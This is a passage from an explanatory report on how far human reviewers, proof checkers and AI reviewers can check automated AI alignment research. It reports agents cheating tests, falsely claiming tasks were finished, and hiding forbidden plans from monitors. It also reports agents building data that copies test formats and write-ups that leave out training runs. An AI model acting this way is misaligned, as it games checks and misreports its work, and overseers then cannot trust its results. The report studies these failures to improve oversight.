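| 30 | 10% | 34% | None | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 3.4% | 20% | 1,500 |

If a reviewer who catches flaws at the *BMJ* rate reads 30 items and finds none, a third of the items could still be flawed. If the flaws are as hard to see as the hard errors, 30 clean readings rule out nothing. The team can't tell from the sample which column applies, because a reviewer who misses every flaw reports the same result as one who had none to find.

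Reviewers can miss flaws even when they read everything. Suppose they spend 750 hours reading each of 150 methods once and find nothing wrong. If they have a 71% chance of missing each flawed method, they would miss all of them 6.5% of the time if there were eight (0.71⁸) and 4.6% of the time if there were nine. Finding nothing would therefore rule out nine or more flawed methods at 95% confidence, but not eight. Vets face the same difficulty when they try to show that a herd has no infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal.

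A clean sample of 300 can still be enough when only average quality matters. For example, if a team wants to use thousands of agent-written training examples and a few bad ones would do little harm, a 3.4% limit on the share of bad ones may be sufficient.

The same sample is very unlikely to catch one decisive error. Suppose that one of 10,000 results contains a mistake that makes an unsafe model look safe. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that result, and the reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing the mistake if it is included, so the overall chance of catching it is 0.9%. The team would correctly conclude from the sample that very few results are flawed, and would still go ahead with the unsafe model. The same problem can occur within a single report. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on an AI research agent, warns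 that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole output.

If the team knows which result its decision depends on, four reviewers can each spend five hours checking that result. Together they have a 75% chance of finding the mistake, assuming that their chances are independent. This takes 20 hours, compared with 1,500 for the random sample.

### Why checking may be easier than producing

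The best argument that a few reviewers are enough is that people don't need to read most of what agents produce, and that the rest is easier to check than it was to create.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay about OpenAI's research plans, Leike argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Most computer scientists also believe that many formal problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to verify. Leike estimates that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them only 77% of the time.

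Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, research by humans would be in trouble too. Someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, so every AI developer would have to solve it again.

Some recent results support reading selectively. OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow took around 10,000 agents, which generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much text, but nobody has to, because a computer verified the final proof. In the August trial, spending five hours reviewing each of the 1,601 methods would take about 8,000 hours. If four reviewers each spent 20 hours on each of the ten winners, the total would be 800 hours.

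The winning solution can also be simple enough for a person to read. In a smaller experiment in the August paper, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. At a minute per example, one person could read all the examples in 40 hours.

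The NeurIPS figures are weaker evidence than they look. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that chose at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.39. Both committees can also miss the same error and accept the paper. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and such a paper may not be correct.

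Leike compares the time people take to check research with the time people take to produce it, but whether reviewers can keep up depends on how fast the agents produce it. In the August trial, a method took at most 1.6 agent-hours on average, so a five-hour check would take at least three times as long as the work. That check might still take less time than having a person invent and test the method. Leike's principle is therefore a good reason to delegate research, but it doesn't show that a small team can check everything it delegates.

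Leike also describes cases where checking is hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test the contents without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. If reviewers aren't allowed to run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Leike also accepts that agents can optimize for any measure of research quality until they produce research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, although the measure may be useful for a while before that happens.

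### Results chosen for the highest score

People usually rely on the results with the best scores, and these are less trustworthy than a typical result. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about five points too high on average. With only five methods, it would be about two points too high.

Flaws can also help a method win. If a share *q* of all methods are flawed, and a flawed method is *k* times as likely to win as a sound one, the share of winners that are flawed is

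*kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

With 5% of methods flawed and *k* = 10, 34% of the winners are flawed. A random sample of all the methods would give a fair estimate of the 5% but would badly understate the share of winners that are flawed. The value of *k* is invented, and it could be below one, since many bugs lower a score. But a script that counts refusals as honest answers raises the scores of the methods that exploit it.

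A fresh test can remove much of the luck without using any reviewer's time. In the August trial, the researchers used the unseen test to choose among the leading methods, then ran a separate audit that had played no part in the choice, with conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods still did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. This is good evidence that the gains were more than luck, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that all the tests share, such as measuring a model's knowledge instead of its honesty.

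Other fields can sometimes settle such doubts with an experiment, whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's reasoning. Google DeepMind treats its search agent's top-scoring materials as leads, because someone still has to make and measure them. Its research agent suggested three existing drugs for liver scarring, and two blocked the scarring in living human cells. The scientist who ran the tests had chosen two other drugs, and neither worked.

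Alignment researchers often lack a test like this, and more time may not help much. If two experienced researchers disagree about whether a benchmark measures honesty, giving each twenty hours instead of five won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

### Evidence about how the work was done

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can look at the authors' reputations and how carefully other physicists reviewed the book. Most real evaluations combine the two. Mathematical referees, for example, check an unknown author's work more closely than a famous author's.

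This weakens Leike's argument from human research. People may recognise a good solution from a colleague partly because they know the colleague was honestly trying to find one. Carlsmith thinks evidence of honest effort may be harder to get for an AI system, which might have learned to please its evaluators or exploit the scoring. If so, reviewers would have to examine an agent's paper more closely than the same paper from a colleague. If each check took ten hours instead of five, a reviewer could check only half as many papers in the same time.

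Researchers can also collect evidence about the process in other ways, for example by training a system on easy problems and testing it on moderately hard ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some reason to trust it on problems that are too hard for people to check. This could save a lot of reading, but it assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody can check the answer.

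Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment experiments, because experiments have helped other sciences correct their mistakes and researchers can test AI models quickly and look inside them. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as an argument that a future model will be safe, when there is no experiment or formal proof to settle the matter. In philosophy and politics, relying on thought and argument alone has left many disagreements unresolved for a very long time. Carlsmith argues from the track records of whole fields and has no measurements of how well people evaluate agents' work.

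The stakes also differ. Developers can usually try again if a bad idea ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but they may not get a second chance if a flawed safety argument persuades them to release a dangerous model.

### Errors that reviewers are less likely to catch

Bowkis and colleagues go further and expect errors in agents' alignment research to be harder to find than errors in people's. They rely mostly on argument, supported by a few measurements of how current models behave. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents can misreport their work when they can't complete a task, but not that reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

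Their point about volume, that hurried reviewers will miss more errors, has the most outside support, including the studies of patent examiners and code reviewers. Nobody has measured the effect on people who review alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training can increase the share of errors that reviewers miss. If people reward an agent for work that looks correct to them, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but keeps making the others. Suppose a set of reports contains 60 conspicuous errors, which reviewers find 60% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which they find 10% of the time. Suppose also that training removes nine-tenths of the conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones.

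| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 60 | 6 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 |
| Errors found | 40 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 17% |
| Errors missed | 60 | 38 |

The detection rate falls by more than half, but the reports contain fewer missed errors than before. In this example, training increases the total number of missed errors only if the agents also produce more than about one and a half times as much work, or if they learn to make new mistakes that look convincing. Bowkis and colleagues think agents' research could contain more errors than people's even after review, but they have no measurements comparing the two.

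Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes that are harder to spot than the revealing file name mentioned earlier. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can identify a text's author from subtle clues. A model might therefore recognise a test written by an agent from details that a person would never think to check. This concern is plausible but based on examples, and it is unclear how common such mistakes are.

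The last major concern is correlated errors, which matter even if every paper is sound by its own standards. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten papers are wrong about once in ten million times. But if the papers all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, then they are all wrong at least 10% of the time. Someone who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a million. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and so are reviewers who trained in the same field. Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of automated researchers are correlated. Deliberate concealment by an agent would make all of these problems worse.

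A reviewer can't discover a shared assumption by reading one paper, so a plan to read only the important results may miss it. Bowkis and colleagues note that a team could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust its judgement about what matters. There is some evidence that agents influence people's choices. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, people chose the option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour it, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have chosen that option anyway. Still, even careful reviewers can't find a decisive error in a paper that the agent never gave them. People could pick some of the papers themselves, but they would need to know enough about the rest of the research to choose well.

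## How proof checkers and AI reviewers change the limit

A few experts can review more of the agents' output if computers do part of the reading. A proof checker can verify the steps of a proof, an AI reviewer can search a paper or program for errors, and agents can write up their work so that it takes less time to check. Each reduces how much people have to read, but people still have to make some of the judgments themselves.

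### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a language for writing formal proofs. Once a computer has checked the steps, people only have to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses, but a small mistake in either can change what has been proved.

A special case of Fermat's last theorem says that the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of another. Suppose someone writes in Lean that there are no natural numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³, and asks an AI agent to prove or disprove it. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so *x* = 0, *y* = 1 and *z* = 1 is a solution. The agent can disprove the statement in one line, and Lean will accept the disproof because it is correct. The original theorem is still true, but the person who wrote the Lean statement forgot to require positive numbers. Rechecking the proof would never reveal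 that omission.

Definitions can cause less obvious trouble. With natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it means on paper. A reader who knows the mathematics but not Lean could easily miss the difference.

Epoch AI faced this risk when it built a test from 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. It took formal statements of 50 problems from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and have passed a first review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

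*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five AI systems up to $300 for each of 68 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). If all 340 attempts had produced ordinary written proofs, referees spending eight to ten hours on each would have needed about 2,700 to 3,400 hours. Because Lean checked the proofs, people only had to check that the 68 problems were stated correctly.

Very little alignment research can currently be written as a formal proof. The August trial's main claims were that trained models behaved better on certain tests, and such claims rest on observation. A team could formally prove that the scoring script in the honesty experiment never gives a point to an answer labelled as a refusal, but not that the labels are right or that the score measures honesty.

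A theorem about alignment may depend on an assumption that only an experiment can test. In debate, one proposed way to supervise advanced AI, two AI systems argue and a person judges. Bowkis and colleagues note that current proposals of this kind assume the person can judge each smaller question clearly and correctly. A formal proof could show what follows from that assumption, but not whether real judges satisfy it.

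### Errors that AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can read ordinary prose and code, so they can check far more of this work. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, describes a search for false theorems in arXiv papers. GPT-6.1 Sol picked out each paper's main theorems and looked for counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded by severity.

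| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The later figure for major errors represents only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, and two or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. But this before-and-after comparison has no control group. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably run an AI check and fixed what it found. More of the later papers may also have contained AI-written arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to spot. The mix of subjects may have changed too.

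A counterexample can save a human reviewer a lot of time, because it may take only minutes to confirm and shows that the theorem is false without anyone having to find the faulty step. The reviewer still has to decide whether it disproves what the author meant to claim. In more than a fifth of the papers in both groups, the theorem had a gap only when read literally, which is the same kind of slip that leads to a wrong statement in Lean. A search for counterexamples can't find a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples.

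Experiments with planted errors cover more kinds of mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. Of the errors the study calls general issues, the best systems found 82% in astrophysics and 84% in machine learning. On the subtlest errors, three of the stronger systems found between 57% and 73%. Two openly available reviewers built for machine learning papers found less than 3% in either field, so a team can't assume that every tool called an AI reviewer will work.

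The best rates for general issues are more than twice those of the *BMJ*'s human reviewers, who found 29% to 33% of major errors. The comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The agents reviewed each change but were not told that it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A model from five months earlier identified it 47.7% of the time.

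The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before adopting a change and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second figure matters more to a team that already has human reviewers, since it suggests that AI could catch many of the bugs they miss. However, the agents did worse on large changes, on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program, and on a company's private code. Some also relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did.

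### Trials with human reviewers

An AI reviewer can find most of the errors in a test and still not help the person who receives its comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. They did some reviews without help, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers told them that AI had written this complete review.

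Developers who were given GPT-4's review found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They accepted 89% of the problems GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned, whereas developers without its help commented on many different parts. This is a reason to have people inspect the work before they see the AI's comments.

GPT-4 is very old, and a current model might well find more serious problems. But even the complete and correct review saved the developers no time, so the model's age is less likely to explain that result. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. AI review will save much human time only if people stop checking some of what it covers, and the trial didn't test whether they could do so safely.

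A 2025 comparison had human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams repeat social science studies. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that the AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding errors in code and data, particularly when a conceptual mistake made the code handle the data wrongly. Such code can run without any warning, so somebody has to compare it with what the researchers intended.

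The largest trials in peer review did not measure whether AI helps reviewers find more errors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI agent commented on more than 20,000 reviews at the ICLR conference to make vague reviews more informative.

Another conference, AAAI, had AI review all 22,977 of its main submissions, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that this took less than 24 hours. At 2.4 hours each, one human review per paper would have taken about 55,000 hours. The 5,834 survey responses from participants on the whole favoured the AI reviews on several points, including technical accuracy. However, people can judge the comments in a review more easily than they can notice the errors it missed.

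In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The AI reviewers also exaggerated minor issues, lost track of long papers and misunderstood methods particular to a field.

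People can also make good AI work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. On analytical tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 out of 7, and people using AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of how strong the model was. The strongest models scored above 6 on their own, so human involvement erased most of the gain from stronger models.

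However, these participants were using a chatbot to produce the work, not reviewing finished work. They also had little financial reason to aim for a 6, because the bonus was the same for any grade from 5 to 7. The trial is a reason not to assume that a person always improves an AI system's work, but it doesn't measure what expert reviewers would do.

### How false alarms use up the time saved

Someone has to read every comment an AI reviewer makes, including the wrong ones. The scientists in Kim's study spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes on each. They were also rating importance and evidence, so only deciding whether to accept or reject a comment might take less time.

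Suppose an expert normally spends five hours on a report, an AI reviewer does three hours of that work instead, and 40% of its comments are useful. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), roughly 40% of the issues that ChatGPT raised but human reviewers did not were meaningful. The table counts the time the expert then spends on the comments.

| Comments per report | Hours to judge all comments | Hours spent on false alarms | Net effect on the expert's time |
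|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 hours saved |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 hours lost |
| 51 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 hours lost |

The last row is realistic. The system that found the most errors in Litvak's experiment made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. It cost only 30 cents a paper to run, but at 9.5 minutes a comment, an expert would need a full working day to judge its comments on one paper.

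A more precise AI reviewer wastes less of the human reviewer's time. When Bianchi and colleagues had experts check 316 mistakes flagged in 60 papers, 83% were real. That is about five flags per paper. At ten minutes per flag, a human would spend about 50 minutes judging them, including about eight on false alarms. But the experts judged only 86 of the 263 real mistakes to be potentially substantive, so a team could still spend much of its time on wrong cross-references and typing errors in formulas.

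The simplest remedy is to have the AI reviewer rank its comments and the human read only the first few. Yang's best agent found most known bugs within five comments, so a short list can be useful. But Yang counted only one known bug per code change. If a report has ten serious errors, five comments can't cover them all.

### Fewer errors and easier checking

Even a good AI reviewer may leave the final work no safer, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a person needs *κ* minutes on average to find it. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the person still hasn't found an existing error is e^(−*V*/*κ*). Fixing an error takes *R* minutes, while missing it costs *c* minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

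(*q*/*κ*) × e^(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*) > 1

The left side is the chance of finding the error in the next minute, multiplied by the time this would save. A person who wants to waste as little time as possible stops when the two sides are equal, at

*V* = *κ* × ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ*)

The chance that an error gets through is then *q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*) = *κ*/(*c* − *R*), which doesn't depend on *q*. The table uses Lijo's example values of 10 minutes for *R* and 600 for *c*.

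| | *q* | *κ* | Minutes spent checking | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20% | 5 | 15.8 | 0.85% |
| AI removes three-quarters of the errors | 5% | 5 | 8.9 | 0.85% |
| Errors take half as long to find | 20% | 2.5 | 9.6 | 0.42% |

In the second row, the AI reviewer saves seven minutes but the finished work is no more reliable. In the third, work that is easier to check saves nearly as much time and also halves the missed errors. The model assumes that the errors left after the AI's review are no harder to find than the rest. If they took people twice as long to find, 1.7% of drafts would have a missed error. (When *q* falls below *κ*/(*c* − *R*), the best choice is not to check at all, and better drafts do then mean fewer errors.)

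People may also trust an AI reviewer too much. Lijo tested how underestimating the number of errors affects checking, though with an AI system as the checker. When Lijo told it that drafts contained a tenth of the actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the system had the true rate. This doesn't show how strongly people would react, but automation bias would push them in the same direction.

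### Short papers and code monitors

In the August trial, Chen and colleagues tried to make the agents' methods easier to check. They froze the agent's short paper on each method before training, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the result. To learn what a method does, a person can read the paper instead of the program. Reading all 1,601 papers at five minutes each would take about 133 hours, while reviewing every method for five hours would take about 8,000 hours.

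The reader must be able to trust that the paper matches the program. One AI monitor compared the two and rejected a method if the program did something materially different or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Another checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. An agent that made any change to approved code had to get approval again.

A later monitor flagged 39 methods for cheating, which shows why these checks were necessary. In eight of them, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that reviewed proposals. In ten, it had made training data that copied the format of a test. Like other field records, these numbers include only the cheating that the monitors found.

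*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an experiment with planted faults that suggests what automated monitors might miss. Automated checkers caught nearly all the failures in running the code when they had the logs, but fewer of the mismatches between the paper and the code. Reading only the short paper is therefore riskier than it looks, because a mismatch would mislead the reader.

Even if every paper matches its program, the winning score can be due to luck. People still have to know how many methods the agents tried and decide whether the tests measure the right thing.

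### Condensing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent periodically condense a whole body of research into a few new studies. They call this compactification. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version would score higher when those predictions were more accurate, and developers could train agents to improve that score.

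Suppose agents have written 1,000 papers. Reviewing them at five hours each would take 5,000 hours. If the papers were condensed into ten new studies, reviewers could spend 20 hours on each, for a total of 200 hours. They would have time to examine each study properly and would no longer have to work out how 1,000 separate results depend on one another. Unlike ten existing papers chosen by an agent, the new studies are supposed to capture what the whole collection found.

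The proposal has not yet been tested, and condensed studies can score well by predicting the original conclusions even if those conclusions are false. If all 1,000 papers rely on the same faulty honesty test, ten studies that repeat the fault would score well. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the fault in ten studies than in 1,000, but only if the ten described the test in enough detail.

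### Whether AI reviewers miss what AI authors miss

In all these uses of AI, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. In the August trial, the agents, the monitor that looked for forbidden shortcuts, and the final check for cheating all used Claude Opus 4.8. If that model doesn't recognise a mistake when writing a program, it may also miss it when reading one.

Litvak's experiment gives this objection some support. Running the same model three times on a paper didn't uncover additional errors, although Litvak didn't explore settings that would make its answers vary more. Suppose an author model makes 100 errors, checks its own work and fixes the 70 it detects. An unrelated reviewer with a 70% detection rate would find 21 of the other 30, leaving nine. Another copy of the author model might find almost none of the 30.

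Using different models catches more errors. Litvak's best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all eleven systems together found 93. If their misses had been unrelated, they would almost certainly have found all 100, so the systems shared some blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this overlap may be agreement on the most important problems.

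Shared blind spots would also change what Gehrunger's figures mean. Suppose 6% of papers have a major error that an AI search can find, and another 4% have one it can't. If three-quarters of authors run the same search before posting and fix what it finds, a later search will report errors in only 1.5% of papers. The measured rate will have fallen by three-quarters, but the real rate will have fallen by less than half, from 10% to 5.5%, because the search can't find the errors in the other 4%.

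AI reviewers are still useful despite this objection. Human reviewers share blind spots too, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms in Kim's study raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. AI reviewers can also catch mistakes in AI-written work, and one found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. A team with a limited budget would probably gain more from a reviewer built on a different company's model than from another copy of the model that wrote the work, and would probably gain even more by adding a person who reads the work independently.

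That person should look especially for what is missing. In one of Litvak's papers, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no AI system flagged the omission. Agents have also left out similar information on their own. In Epoch AI's research test, one model's write-up omitted its repeated training runs. Every sentence in such a report can be true, so the reviewer can learn about the other runs only by asking for the full log.
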